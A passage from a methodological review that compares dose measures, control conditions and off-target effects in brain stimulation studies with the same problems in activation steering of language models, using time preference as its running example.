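The strongest setting changes the residual stream by a very large amount. If the added vector is perpendicular to the stream, it turns the stream by about 32 degrees at layer 24 and about 20 degrees at layer 48. A coefficient of just 73 at layer 24 would have matched the relative strength at layer 48. The researchers compared layers at equal α, so the earlier layers received a larger relative dose.

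Equal relative strength doesn't guarantee an equal effect either. Raj held η at 20% at seven depths in four models, steered one behaviour at a time and measured the change in the other six. Steering 42% of the way through the model raised or lowered the probability of answers showing those other behaviours by about 0.036 on average, compared with 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths. A short vector in one direction may affect later layers much more than a long vector in another.

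The third measure, KL divergence, captures what the model does with the added vector. A researcher runs the model on text unrelated to the target behaviour, with and without steering, and compares its predictions for the next token:

KL = Σ p₀(x) × ln [ p₀(x) / p₁(x) ]

Here p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of token x without and with steering, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before steering. If steering changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the KL divergence is 0.037. If it changes them to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.37, ten times as large. Raj averaged the divergence over 48 prompts, eight for each of the six behaviours that the vector was not meant to change, and used the average to match control vectors to the steering vector.

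KL divergence on unrelated text resembles the motor threshold because both measure a response somewhere other than the target. Researchers can measure it at every setting and for every vector, but it depends on the texts they choose and doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. For example, replacing "large" with "big" raises KL divergence without making the model worse. Reporting α makes an experiment reproducible, reporting η shows how far the researchers pushed the activations, and reporting KL divergence shows how much the output changed as a result.

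### More steering is not always more effective

Mráz and Shenk tested their layer-40 vector on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model plans multi-day trips within a budget. They gave the model 180 requests, covering three levels of difficulty and three trip lengths. Each plan had to cover transport, accommodation, meals and attractions for every day.

Mráz and Shenk measured the share of all common-sense checks that the plans passed, because the other scores left little room to detect a change. Without steering, the model delivered a plan for 96.7% of requests, but almost none of its plans met every requirement. Moderate steering towards the long term raised the share of checks passed, and steering towards the short term lowered it. Very strong steering towards the long term also lowered it. They suggest that the model's text was starting to lose coherence at a strength of 128.

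At layer 40, the highest strength Mráz and Shenk tried, 128, produced the most patient answers about money, with an average multiplier of 1.12, but made the model worse at planning. Someone who looked only at the answers about money would have picked it as the best setting. The improvement in planning at moderate strengths is less certain, because Mráz and Shenk don't know which checks changed, and a vector that made answers more thorough could have raised the score without affecting time preference.

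### How often a chosen setting holds up

The strength that works best in one experiment may do so partly by luck. Raj tested how often a chosen setting still works on new data, using four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, coordination with other AI systems, and myopic reward. Myopic reward is the preference for immediate rewards that Panickssery and colleagues had steered.

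Raj divided the questions for each behaviour into three sets, using the first to build the vector and the second to choose the layer. The choice was based on how far steering at each layer could move the behaviour in both directions. Raj then measured how nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at the chosen layer affected the behaviour and performance on three general benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (plausible continuations of everyday situations).

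Raj accepted a coefficient only if the measured capability loss and the worst value in its 95% confidence interval were both within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on all three benchmarks. Raj then chose the accepted coefficient with the largest effect on the behaviour, and froze the layer and the coefficient.

Raj tested the frozen setting on the third set of questions and on new benchmark questions. A setting passed if its effect on the behaviour was still reliably above zero and its loss on every benchmark was within the budget. If it failed, Raj didn't choose another. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions gave 56 cases for each budget.

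| Budget | Cases with a nonzero setting | Effect on behaviour held | Capability held | Both held | Survival of nonzero settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | not stated | not stated | 43 | 76.8% |

In the other 32 cases at the 1-point budget, the procedure selected no steering. If those count as failures to find a usable setting, 16% of the 56 cases succeeded at that budget, compared with 71% at 3 points and 77% at 5.

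The effects on behaviour were very stable, with the probability of the intended answer rising by an average of 0.125 on the questions used for choosing and 0.124 on new ones. Capability held up less well, but the low survival under the 1-point budget may be due more to the size of the benchmarks than to damage to the models, as Raj partly acknowledges. Suppose that steering changes 4% of a model's answers on a benchmark, half for the better and half for the worse, leaving its true accuracy unchanged. With 1,500 questions, the confidence interval extends about one point either side of the measured change, so this harmless intervention would fail the 1-point budget about half the time on that benchmark alone. It would need about 3,100 questions to have an 80% chance of passing.

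Selecting the best coefficient adds to the problem. Some coefficients pass the first test by chance and then fail on new questions. This is why the chosen setting should be frozen and tested on new questions, and the same applies to the best layer or strength in a time-preference experiment.

For myopic reward, Raj used 600 questions to build the vector, 200 to choose the setting and 200 to test it. The chosen layer was 13 of 32 in Llama 2 and Mistral, 12 of 32 in Llama 3.1 and 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5, which is about two-fifths of the way through the first three models and two-thirds of the way through Qwen2.5. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also had most success at layers past the middle of their Qwen3 model, so that region is a sensible place to start in Qwen models. Raj doesn't report survival separately for each behaviour, so the 72.7% is not an estimate for vectors that change patience. The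 test also measured the probability of a short-sighted answer, not a discount rate or an indifference multiplier.

Two limits affect how far others should copy the protocol. First, Raj chose the layer only for its effect on behaviour, so a different layer might have given the same effect with less damage. Second, a budget protects only the abilities it covers. At the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 10 points on average, though only 14 of the 56 individual results were clearly below zero. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and this damage rose closely with relative strength, η (a rank correlation of 0.82), so η is a useful warning sign even for untested abilities.

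### Finding a working range

A dose-response curve shows how the effect changes as the dose rises. For time preference, it should plot the logarithm of the indifference multiplier against η, with a separate curve for short and long delays. Researchers can build one and choose a setting from it as follows:

1. Measure the length of the steering vector and the average length of the unsteered residual stream at each candidate layer, at the same tokens where the steering will act.
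2. Choose strengths by η instead of α. A series that doubles, such as 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%, covers a wide range cheaply. Include zero and test both directions.
3. Decide how much loss is acceptable, and on which tasks, before looking at any results. Check that the tasks have enough questions to detect a loss of that size.
4. At every strength, measure the multiplier, the consistency of the choices, the share of answers that can't be classified, the protected tasks and the KL divergence on unrelated text.
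5. Find the range in which the multiplier moves steadily in the intended direction and every protected measure stays within its budget.
6. Choose a setting inside that range, freeze it and test it on new questions. If it fails, report the failure. Choosing another setting requires another set of new questions.

Raj's rule in the sixth step is to take the largest effect the budget allows. This suits a study of how far steering can go, but it puts the setting at the edge of what is acceptable. Someone who wants a particular level of patience should use the smallest strength that reaches it. They can also test control directly by fitting the curve at some strengths and predicting the multiplier at another before measuring it.

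Researchers should publish α, the vector's length, η, the KL divergence, and the layer and tokens at which they steered, for every strength they tried. The equivalent for a TMS study is each person's motor threshold and actual output, the number of people who reached the machine's limit, and the number and timing of the pulses.

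## Choosing control interventions

Even when the dose is known, a change in choices doesn't show which part of an intervention caused it. A control intervention should match the real one in everything except the feature the researcher thinks caused the change. If both interventions change choices equally, that feature was not the cause.

### What volunteers notice

TMS induces a current in the cortex, but the coil also clicks loudly, the field stimulates the skin, and facial muscles often twitch (Duecker and Sack, 2015, *Rethinking the role of sham TMS*). These sensations can distract people or make them more alert. They can also lead people to expect an effect, and that expectation might change their answers even if the stimulation did nothing to the brain. A good sham has to produce the same sensations and expectations.

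One kind of sham uses an ordinary coil, tilted so that only its edge touches the head. It sounds like real TMS, but some of the field may still reach the brain. Another uses a shielded coil that stimulates neither brain nor skin, with electrodes that give the scalp a small shock at each click. Experienced volunteers can still tell the difference, because the shock feels more electrical than a magnetic pulse. Duecker and Sack suggest giving the shocks during real TMS as well, to mask the difference.

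*The Role of Expectation and Beliefs* reports an experiment in which 55% of volunteers correctly identified real theta-burst stimulation and 74% correctly identified sham. If everyone answered either "real" or "sham", 55% believed the stimulation was real when they received it, but only 26% believed this when they received sham. A gap that large could make an effect of belief look like an effect of stimulation. Volunteers also guessed better on their second visit, which is a problem for experiments that give each person both conditions.

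Real tDCS makes the skin itch and tingle, and sham tDCS imitates this by switching the current on briefly. O’Connell, Cossar and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking Clinical Trials of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, tested the sham at 2 milliamperes on 100 people who had never had tDCS, and found that it did not adequately blind either the volunteers or the assessors. Greinacher, Buhôt and colleagues (2019), in *The time course of ineffective sham‐blinding*, compared 10 minutes of current with a 20-second sham at 1 milliampere in 32 adults, and found that blinding failed there too.

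*Blinding in tDCS Studies* is more reassuring. In all but one experiment, volunteers did no better than chance at guessing which condition they were in, and there was no evidence that correct guesses changed the effect on memory. Expectations could matter more in studies of patience, though, because someone who expects to become impatient can simply choose the $20 now, whereas believing in the stimulation won't help anyone recall a forgotten word. Researchers who study patience should therefore ask volunteers which condition they think they had. Few researchers do so even in medicine. According to Duecker and Sack, under 15% of randomised clinical trials with sham TMS reported whether blinding had worked.

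### Another site, task or time

Even a perfect sham can't show that the stimulated region matters, because stimulating some other region might have had the same effect. Duecker and Sack argue that researchers always need a second condition with real stimulation, at another site or another time.

*Theta-burst TMS of lateral occipital cortex reduces BOLD responses across category-selective areas* reports that stimulating an area that responds to pictures of scenes lowered activity in a second scene area further along the visual system. Stimulating a nearby area that responds to faces also lowered activity in the second scene area, so the effect was not specific to the scene network. A comparison with sham alone would have suggested that the first scene area passes information about scenes to the second.

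In Soutschek and colleagues' experiments on the right TPJ, the area that processes touch served as an active control site. Volunteers stimulated there also heard the clicks and felt the pulses but, unlike the TPJ groups, did not become less patient. The match is imperfect because sensations differ across the scalp. In one of Duecker and Sack's experiments, sham pulses on one side of the head drew attention to that side and helped people detect targets there. The strictest design therefore gives real and sham stimulation at both sites and calculates

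effect = (target real − target sham) − (control real − control sham)

If real stimulation raises immediate choices by 12 points over sham at the target and by 3 at the control site, 9 points are specific to the target.

| Control | What it holds constant | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sham at the same site | Coil position, clicks and, ideally, expectations | Any real stimulation would have had this effect |
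| Real stimulation at another site | Clicks, pulses and most expectations | One site is more uncomfortable than the other |
| Another task after the same stimulation | Everything about the stimulation | The other task is less sensitive to any disturbance |
| The same stimulation at another time | Site and sensations | The sensations distract people more at one moment than at another |

Figner and colleagues included choices between two delayed rewards as a control task. A control time suits short pulses delivered during a decision. It is harder to arrange when stimulation precedes the whole task, because people may have practised or grown tired by the time the effect of stimulation wears off.

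### Why an unsteered model is not enough

Adding a large vector can disturb a model's computation in ways unrelated to the vector's meaning, much as brain stimulation can affect people through its clicks or itching. An unsteered baseline shows what the model chose before steering, but doesn't control for these disturbances. It resembles a "no TMS" condition, which *How Can Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Be Used to Modulate Episodic Memory?* describes as giving the least control over non-specific effects.

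The usual next step is to add a random vector of the same length. Mráz and Shenk did this at each layer, using a random direction perpendicular to their steering vector. The random vector moved the share of long-term choices by at most 5.6 percentage points, compared with 59.4 for the steering vector. These figures may not be measured in the same way, because 59.4 is the gap between adding and subtracting the steering vector. Compared with the unsteered model, the steering vector moved the share by at most 43.1 points at that layer, still nearly eight times as much as the random vector.

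On the money questions, the random vectors had more effect. The ratio of the indifference multiplier at a strength of −128 to the one at +128 was between 0.39 and 1.69 for the random vectors, depending on the layer, and between 4.55 and 14.46 for the steering vectors. At 0.39, reversing the random vector changed the multiplier about 2.6-fold, in the opposite direction to the steering vector. The effects of the random vectors don't explain why steering worked in the same direction at all seven layers. But with only one random vector per layer, Mráz and Shenk can't estimate how often chance would produce a ratio as large as the smallest steering ratio, 4.55.

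A random direction can also shift behaviour consistently. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo-3.1-32B while it wrote stories, trying to change the share of events that alter relationships between characters. They generated 100 stories per condition at each steering strength. The table gives the changes in percentage points at the two highest strengths.

| Condition | Second-highest strength | Highest strength |
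|---|---|---|
| Vector added, against no steering | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Vector subtracted, against no steering | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| Random direction, against no steering | −6.6 | −7.8 |
| Vector added, against random direction | +23.7 | +33.9 |
| Vector subtracted, against random direction | −17.8 | −24.9 |

The vector seems better at removing such events than at adding them when compared with no steering, but better at adding them when compared with the random direction. Jung and colleagues used only one random direction, so others might have shifted the baseline differently.

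Testing both signs of the vector is another control that takes few resources. In a pilot with Gemma-4-31B, adding the vector at the third-highest strength lowered the share of these events by 11.7 points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 13.9. Most of the stories had degenerated (22 of 30 with the vector added and 29 of 30 with it subtracted). A researcher who only subtracted the vector could have mistaken this damage for the intended effect.

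### Matching disruption instead of length

A steering vector may shift a model's preferences more than a random vector of the same length simply because it disturbs the model's output more overall.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, therefore matched vectors by KL divergence. For a small push of strength c along a direction v,

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in each direction. Matching length leaves vᵀFv free to vary. Luo and colleagues instead adjusted c separately for every vector until the KL divergence on unrelated prompts lay between 0.09 and 0.11. They did this without looking at the behaviour they were testing.

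That behaviour was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Luo and colleagues built a CAA vector against it at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B and tested the vector on 128 questions. Their score compares the model's raw scores for the two possible answers, and steering raised it by an average of 4.23. They then ran 960 control vectors, 320 from each of three families:

- **Random directions** could point anywhere in activation space.
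- **Subspace directions** were random mixtures of the eight directions along which the model's activations varied most.
- **Sign-randomized directions** came from the same pairs of answers as the real vector, but each pair's difference was kept or reversed at random before averaging.

| Control family | 95th percentile of effects | Controls above 4.23 | Adjusted p | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
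| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | Pass |
| Subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | Pass |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | Fail |

Luo and colleagues had set the threshold at 0.01 in advance. The vector failed narrowly, and would have passed if two sign-randomized controls had beaten it instead of four.

Luo and colleagues had also required the vector to do well on its worst questions, judged by the seventh-lowest of the 128 individual effects. This effect was −1.50, so steering moved at least seven answers the wrong way. The vector failed this part of the test against all three families, and so failed overall. The researchers don't know how often a vector that works would pass this part, so they treat the result as a failure to establish specificity, not as evidence that the vector has none.

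The random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the real vector's effect. With only the unsteered model for comparison, that quarter would have looked like an effect of the vector's meaning. Direction also clearly mattered, because subtracting the vector lowered the score by 3.90.

The exact direction mattered less. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, from 1 if they point the same way, through 0 if they are perpendicular, to −1 if they are opposite. Controls with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of its effect on average, and those at about 0.7 had 91%. These averages pool families of controls that also differ in other ways. Still, they suggest that many vectors would have worked almost as well, so successful steering doesn't show that a vector is the one direction that represents a concept.

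### Why sign-randomized vectors often point at the target

Reversing the differences at random can leave the target direction in the control vector. Suppose that 100 pairs of answers all differ by the same vector, d, and the researcher tosses a coin for each pair, reversing the difference on tails. With 55 heads and 45 tails, the average is 0.1d, which becomes d again when the researcher scales it up to match the original dose. With 45 heads and 55 tails, the result is −d. Using more pairs typically makes the average shorter, but rescaling restores its length.

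Real pairs also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the target, so the leftover points partly elsewhere. Luo and colleagues estimate how far the cosines will spread with

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

Here dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the average direction scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square. A is high when the individual differences lie mostly along the average direction. It was 0.61 for this vector, and the measured standard deviation of the cosines was 0.58. A quarter of the sign-randomized vectors had a cosine above 0.5, compared with none of the random ones. All four that beat the real vector had cosines above 0.8.

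The real vector therefore failed partly because some of the control vectors were near copies of it. The p-value can still be valid if, without a real effect, both orders within each pair would have been equally likely. But the comparison can't show how the vector performs against unrelated directions. Rescaling also discards the length of the average, which is evidence that the pairs agree. Researchers who use this control should publish A and the cosines, which they can calculate from the saved activations.

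### Positive controls

Failing such a test is informative only if some vector can pass it. Luo and colleagues therefore ran a positive control, an intervention that should succeed if the test works. Their vector for making a model continue English text in French passed every part of the test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector meant to reduce toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

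These tests used 512 questions and 999 controls per family, so they don't show that the original 128 questions were enough. All the passes became failures when Luo and colleagues slightly relaxed the assumption about the order within pairs. The positive controls make it less likely that the test is impossible to pass, but they don't measure how many good vectors it would reject.

### Control tasks and blind scoring

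Luo and colleagues also tested the vectors on 64 facts, once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right. A vector that makes a model more truthful should improve the score in the first case without lowering it in the second. Across two models and two scoring methods, steering improved the score in all four combinations when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of the four when the user was right. This suggests that steering had made the models more likely to contradict people.

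Answer coding matters in a similar way. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared each steering vector with five random vectors. The average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original answer coding and about zero when the coding was reversed. The random vectors alone would not have revealed this problem, because the steering vectors easily outperformed them under the original coding.

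For free-text answers, Luo and colleagues compared human raters with an automatic judge, Gemma-3-27B. Three people rated 1,368 responses without knowing the condition and agreed on the truthfulness of every one. The judge's macro-F1 against their ratings was 0.56, well below the 0.80 that the researchers had required. Macro-F1 combines missed and false labels in each category and averages over the categories, with 1 as a perfect score. It counts rare categories as heavily as common ones, and 1,141 of the responses were correct, so the judge may have been right more often than 0.56 suggests, but steering is meant to reduce the rare wrong answers.

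In the human ratings, steering improved factual correction in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. Luo and colleagues treated the judge's 246,528 labels as exploratory. Hiding the condition from a judge removes one source of bias, but the judge can still label responses incorrectly.

The text may also reveal the condition. The critical review *Transcranial direct current stimulation* notes that real tDCS can visibly widen blood vessels near the eye, so the experimenter can tell who received it. Repetitive or broken text could similarly identify a heavily steered model. Jung and colleagues hid the condition from their automatic annotator, but people had checked its labels only on unsteered stories. A better check would have people rate a sample from every condition, including the controls and the highest steering strength.

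### Why Raj's vectors passed

Raj reached a more favourable conclusion with similar controls. For each of 109 frozen settings, Raj drew 20 vectors of each of three control types. All three types had almost no effect on average, unlike the steering vectors. The table shows how often the steering vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its controls' effects.

| Control | All four models | Llama 3.1 |
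|---|---|---|
| Random, matched by length | 96% | 91% |
| Random, matched by KL divergence | 84% | 84% |
| Sign-randomized, matched by length | 72% | 53% |

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The effects of sign-randomized vectors average close to zero because some vectors point towards the target and others point away from it, so beating their average is easy. Luo and colleagues instead tested whether the real vector beat nearly every individual control. Raj's percentages are closer to that test and show the same weakness, with sign-randomized vectors the hardest controls to beat.

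Raj's standard was also easier to meet. Raj's threshold, the 97.5th percentile of 20 controls, lies between the two highest, whereas Luo and colleagues required the vector to beat all but two of 320 sign-randomized controls and to do well on its worst questions. Raj matched only the random directions by KL divergence, and averaged over settings that pushed each behaviour up and down. In that average, a shift that any disturbance would cause counts as a gain in one direction and a loss in the other, so it tends to cancel. This may be why Raj's random vectors averaged near zero while those of Luo and colleagues did not.

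Raj's evidence covers seven behaviours in four models, so it better supports the claim that CAA vectors usually do more than disturb a model. Luo and colleagues studied one vector in more detail, and their results better show how little such an effect establishes about a vector's meaning.

### Telling the model to be patient

Neither time-preference paper compared its vector with a plain instruction, such as "Prefer larger rewards even when they take longer to arrive." The instruction would be a useful positive control. If it doesn't lower the indifference multiplier, the questions may be unable to detect patience, and a vector's failure to lower the multiplier would be only weak evidence that the vector doesn't affect patience.

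The instruction is also the baseline that steering has to beat, and recent comparisons of the two are mixed. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), prompting did best on AxBench, a benchmark for steering models towards particular concepts, but a new steering method did better on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion. The method in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which adjusts the steering strength at each token, compared well with prompting on AxBench and on personas but did worse on complex instructions. Both methods improve on ordinary steering vectors like the one Mráz and Shenk used, so their successes don't show that a simple patience vector would match a prompt.

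For a fair comparison, researchers should try several wordings of the prompt and choose among them using the same questions they use to choose the steering vector's layer and strength. They can then set the prompt and the vector to produce the same multiplier at 30 days and compare the two at other delays.

### Vectors for rival meanings

A random direction has no particular meaning, so a patience vector that outperforms one may still work through urgency or abstraction. Rios-Sialer and colleagues list emotion and urgency among the neighbouring concepts that future work should examine. The direct test is to build vectors for those concepts and ask the model the same money questions while steering with each one.

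An urgency vector could come from pairs of answers with the same time horizon but different tones, such as a calm and an urgent description of a task due on Friday. An abstraction vector could come from general and concrete descriptions of the same ten-year plan. Researchers would match these vectors to the patience vector by KL divergence. If the urgency vector changes the multiplier as much as the patience vector does, and with the same pattern across delays, they can't attribute the patience vector's effect to time preference.

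*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows why random vectors are not sufficient controls. In a Qwen model, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random vector of equal length. But three structured comparison vectors had effects between 0.612 and 0.665, so the effect was not specific to the intended vector. The same method was specific in a Llama model, where the intended vector had an effect of 0.824 and none of the comparison vectors exceeded 0.085.

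An urgency vector might also work because it overlaps with the patience vector, so researchers should report the cosine between them. They can then remove the overlap:

v′ = v − (v · u)u

where v is the patience vector and u is the urgency vector scaled to length 1. If v′ still changes the multiplier at a matched KL divergence, the effect doesn't depend on the direction they identified as urgency. If the effect disappears, the result is ambiguous, because the two concepts may share a direction in the model and the subtraction may have removed part of the time preference as well.

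### Which controls to add first

This section ranks the controls for a claim about time preference by how much weaker the claim would be without them. The unsteered model is the baseline for all of them, but comparing against it rules out only the explanation that the model already chose that way before steering.

1. **Vectors for rival meanings, matched by KL divergence**, remove the explanation that urgency, abstraction or another related concept changed the choices. They are the closest counterpart to an active control site.
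2. **Control questions**, such as equal sums now and later or the same options in reverse order, remove the explanation that the vector favours a position, a label or the word "later".
3. **Many random directions, matched by KL divergence**, remove the explanation that any disturbance of that size would have done the same. One random direction is too few.
4. **The same vector with its sign reversed** removes the explanation that damage to the model pushes its choices one way regardless of the vector's direction.
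5. **Scoring by people who don't know the condition**, on a sample from every condition, removes the explanation that an automatic judge produced the effect. Multiple-choice answers that a program can read reliably don't need this.
6. **A plain instruction to be patient** removes the explanation that a failed vector failed because the questions can't detect patience. It also tests whether steering offers anything that a prompt doesn't.
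7. **Sign-randomized vectors, published with their cosines**, remove the explanation that any vector built from the same answers would work, whichever answers carried the long-term label. They come last because a vector can fail this test by losing to near copies of itself.

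## Testing for off-target effects

Good controls show whether a vector's direction, or the site of stimulation, caused a change in choices, but not what else changed. An off-target effect is any change other than the intended one, and it can happen in three ways. The intervention may reach the wrong place, as when current spreads far from an electrode. It may reach the right place but change behaviour by disturbing other regions or layers that depend on it. Or it may change several other functions along with the intended one, so that a more patient model also writes longer answers or refuses fewer harmful requests. The first two can lead a researcher to credit the wrong region or layer. The third matters even when the explanation is right, because anyone who uses the steered model gets all the changes.

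### Where the current goes

In 2018, Nejati and colleagues placed one tDCS electrode to target the right orbitofrontal cortex and the other to target the left DLPFC. People discounted delayed rewards less steeply whichever electrode was the anode. For their review, Moro and colleagues simulated the electric field from this arrangement. In the simulation, the current flowed through most of the prefrontal cortex but barely reached the orbitofrontal cortex, if at all. Moro and colleagues didn't publish the simulated values, so readers can't check how little current reached it. Still, anyone who relied on the electrode's label would have credited the effect to the orbitofrontal cortex, which the current largely missed.

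The current spreads partly because tDCS electrodes are large. The position of the second electrode can also change the result. In experiments by Shen and colleagues that the review lists, an anode over the left DLPFC reduced discounting when the researchers aimed no electrode at the right DLPFC, but not when they placed the cathode there.

The same group then tried to reach the orbitofrontal cortex more directly. In *Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) over the orbitofrontal cortex reduces delay discounting*, Moro, Saccenti and colleagues (2023) put two electrodes, each five centimetres square, on the left and right of the forehead and passed 2 milliamperes between them for 20 minutes. In a model based on a standard head template, the stimulation reached the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides and was much weaker in the DLPFC, but it inevitably also reached the frontopolar cortex,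 at the front of the brain. Half of the 42 participants had the anode on the left and half had it on the right, and everyone also had a sham session. Real stimulation reduced discounting (p = 0.0003), and the direction of the current made no significant difference.

The modelling leaves some doubt about which tissue produced the effect. The published maps show electric potential, but neurons respond to the electric field, which is how steeply the potential changes from point to point. With two electrodes placed symmetrically, the potential is close to zero along the midline even if a strong current crosses it. The maps therefore can't show whether the stimulation spared the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex. The paper's results section describes appreciable stimulation there, but its discussion calls it marginal. A template also can't show how the field differed among the 42 people.

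The stimulation could make people more patient by affecting the frontopolar cortex rather than the orbitofrontal cortex. The review lists two experiments that targeted the frontopolar cortex, one of them with 90 people, and neither found a change in discounting. That makes this explanation less likely, although in both experiments the second electrode was on top of the head, so the current took a different path. The evidence that the stimulation makes people more patient is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does so through the orbitofrontal cortex. Researchers who use tDCS should publish a map of the electric field, ideally modelled on each volunteer's brain scan, and name every region it reaches.

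In a language model, a researcher knows exactly which layer received the vector. Rios-Sialer and colleagues took a vector from one layer and added it at another. This is the closest equivalent to misplacing an electrode, because the same direction can represent something different in the second layer.

### Why sudden disruption can mislead

*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) compared sudden, temporary silencing of brain areas with permanent damage to the same areas. When the researchers silenced an area called Nif in zebra finches with a drug, the birds' learned courtship songs lost their structure. But birds recover their songs after permanent damage to Nif. The silencing experiment alone would have wrongly suggested that birds need Nif to sing.

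Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* reports that the team first noticed the problem by accident, in rats. They had trained the animals to press a lever in a particular pattern, and silencing part of the motor cortex with a drug stopped them from doing it. The lead researcher, Bence Ölveczky, damaged that area in one rat while injecting the drug, so he destroyed the whole area. Ten days later the rat pressed the lever correctly. It had not practised in the meantime, so it was unlikely to have relearned the skill with other tissue. The team found the same difference between temporary and permanent loss in more rats.

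Nif sends signals to an area called HVC, which the bird does need for singing. When those signals suddenly stop, activity in HVC probably becomes abnormal, and the song is severely disrupted. After permanent damage, HVC has time to adjust to working without them. The effect of sudden silencing therefore includes both the loss of what the area itself contributes and the disruption to everything that relies on it. Adjustment can restore behaviour without restoring normal activity. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of HVC's inhibitory neurons, which disrupted the birds' songs for 30 to 90 days. The birds eventually sang much as before, even though some of the activity in HVC was still abnormal.

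Brief interference doesn't always have such a large effect. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, researchers used 200-millisecond flashes of light to interfere with Nif's connections to HVC in four birds during singing, and detected no change in the song. The size and length of a disturbance probably determine how far it spreads.

Permanent damage can mislead in the opposite direction by hiding what an area normally does. *Methods matter*, a guide to these techniques in animals, gives the example of rapid eye movements, which either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus can trigger. An animal that loses one of these areas recovers, but an animal that loses both has lasting trouble making the movements. So an animal that recovers from damage to the frontal eye field can manage without it, but may still use it when healthy.

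Figner's TMS result conflicts with the normal discounting that Fellows and Farah found after dorsolateral damage. Other tissue may have taken over after the injury, but the songbird experiments suggest that TMS may instead have disturbed a region that relies on signals from the DLPFC, such as the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Slow TMS should cause less sudden disruption than a silencing drug, but researchers can't distinguish the two explanations from the choices alone. They can look for indirect effects by scanning connected regions after stimulation, as Soutschek and colleagues did for the temporoparietal junction.

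### How later layers respond

Language models can also react to an intervention, and do so within a single answer. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare the songbird results with a 2024 finding by Rushing and Nanda. When Rushing and Nanda removed attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention, later components partly compensated for the loss, by an amount that varied from one input to another.

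Suppose removing a head directly lowers the score of the correct answer by 2.0, and later heads respond by raising it by 1.2. The researcher sees a drop of only 0.8 and may conclude that the head hardly matters. The error with Nif was the opposite, since the rest of the system made the area look more important than it was. Hu and colleagues point out that the change after an intervention reflects both the targeted component and the response of everything else.

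Steering adds something instead of removing it, and later layers may cancel part of it or amplify it. Researchers can measure this directly, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. They run the model on the same text with and without steering, and compare the stream at a later layer m, at a token where they added the vector:

h′ₘ − hₘ = αv + R

Here h′ₘ is the steered stream, hₘ is the unsteered one, αv is the added vector, and R is the resulting change in the combined output of the layers in between. Those layers are compensating for the steering if R points against v and amplifying it if R points along v. If R is long but points in some other direction, steering has caused changes that have little to do with v, and the researcher should expect off-target effects.

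A large vector also has an indirect effect that doesn't depend on its meaning. Transformers like Qwen3 rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer processes it, so a vector that lengthens the stream shrinks everything else in it. At layer 24, Mráz and Shenk's strongest setting added a vector 63% as long as the stream. If that vector was perpendicular to the stream, everything else reached the next layer about 16% weaker.

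### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Even a vector that acts where and how it should may change more than one behaviour. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured this in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They built a difference-of-means vector for each of 67 behaviours, including initiative, thoroughness and refusal. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed their target behaviour.

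The researchers steered with each vector at five strengths, chosen so that the text didn't break down, on 96 prompts ranging from coding problems to emotional support. Another language model scored every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4. For each pair of behaviours, the researchers calculated how much the score for one changed as they steered the other more strongly. The result is a cross-effect matrix, a table with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

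Steering had significant side effects in 33% to 50% of the pairs, or about 22 to 33 per vector. The typical significant effect was a modest 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, but a few exceeded a full point. In the smallest model, steering towards minimal answers lowered initiative by 0.90 points. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, although the researchers tried them on just a handful of pairs.

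About 64% of the variation in the matrix lay along a single dimension from terse to elaborate, with initiative, depth of explanation and step-by-step help rising or falling together. Response length accounted for at most 19% of the effects, so longer answers were only a small part of the reason. A patience vector could easily move a model along the same dimension, because a long-term answer usually needs more explanation than a short-term one.

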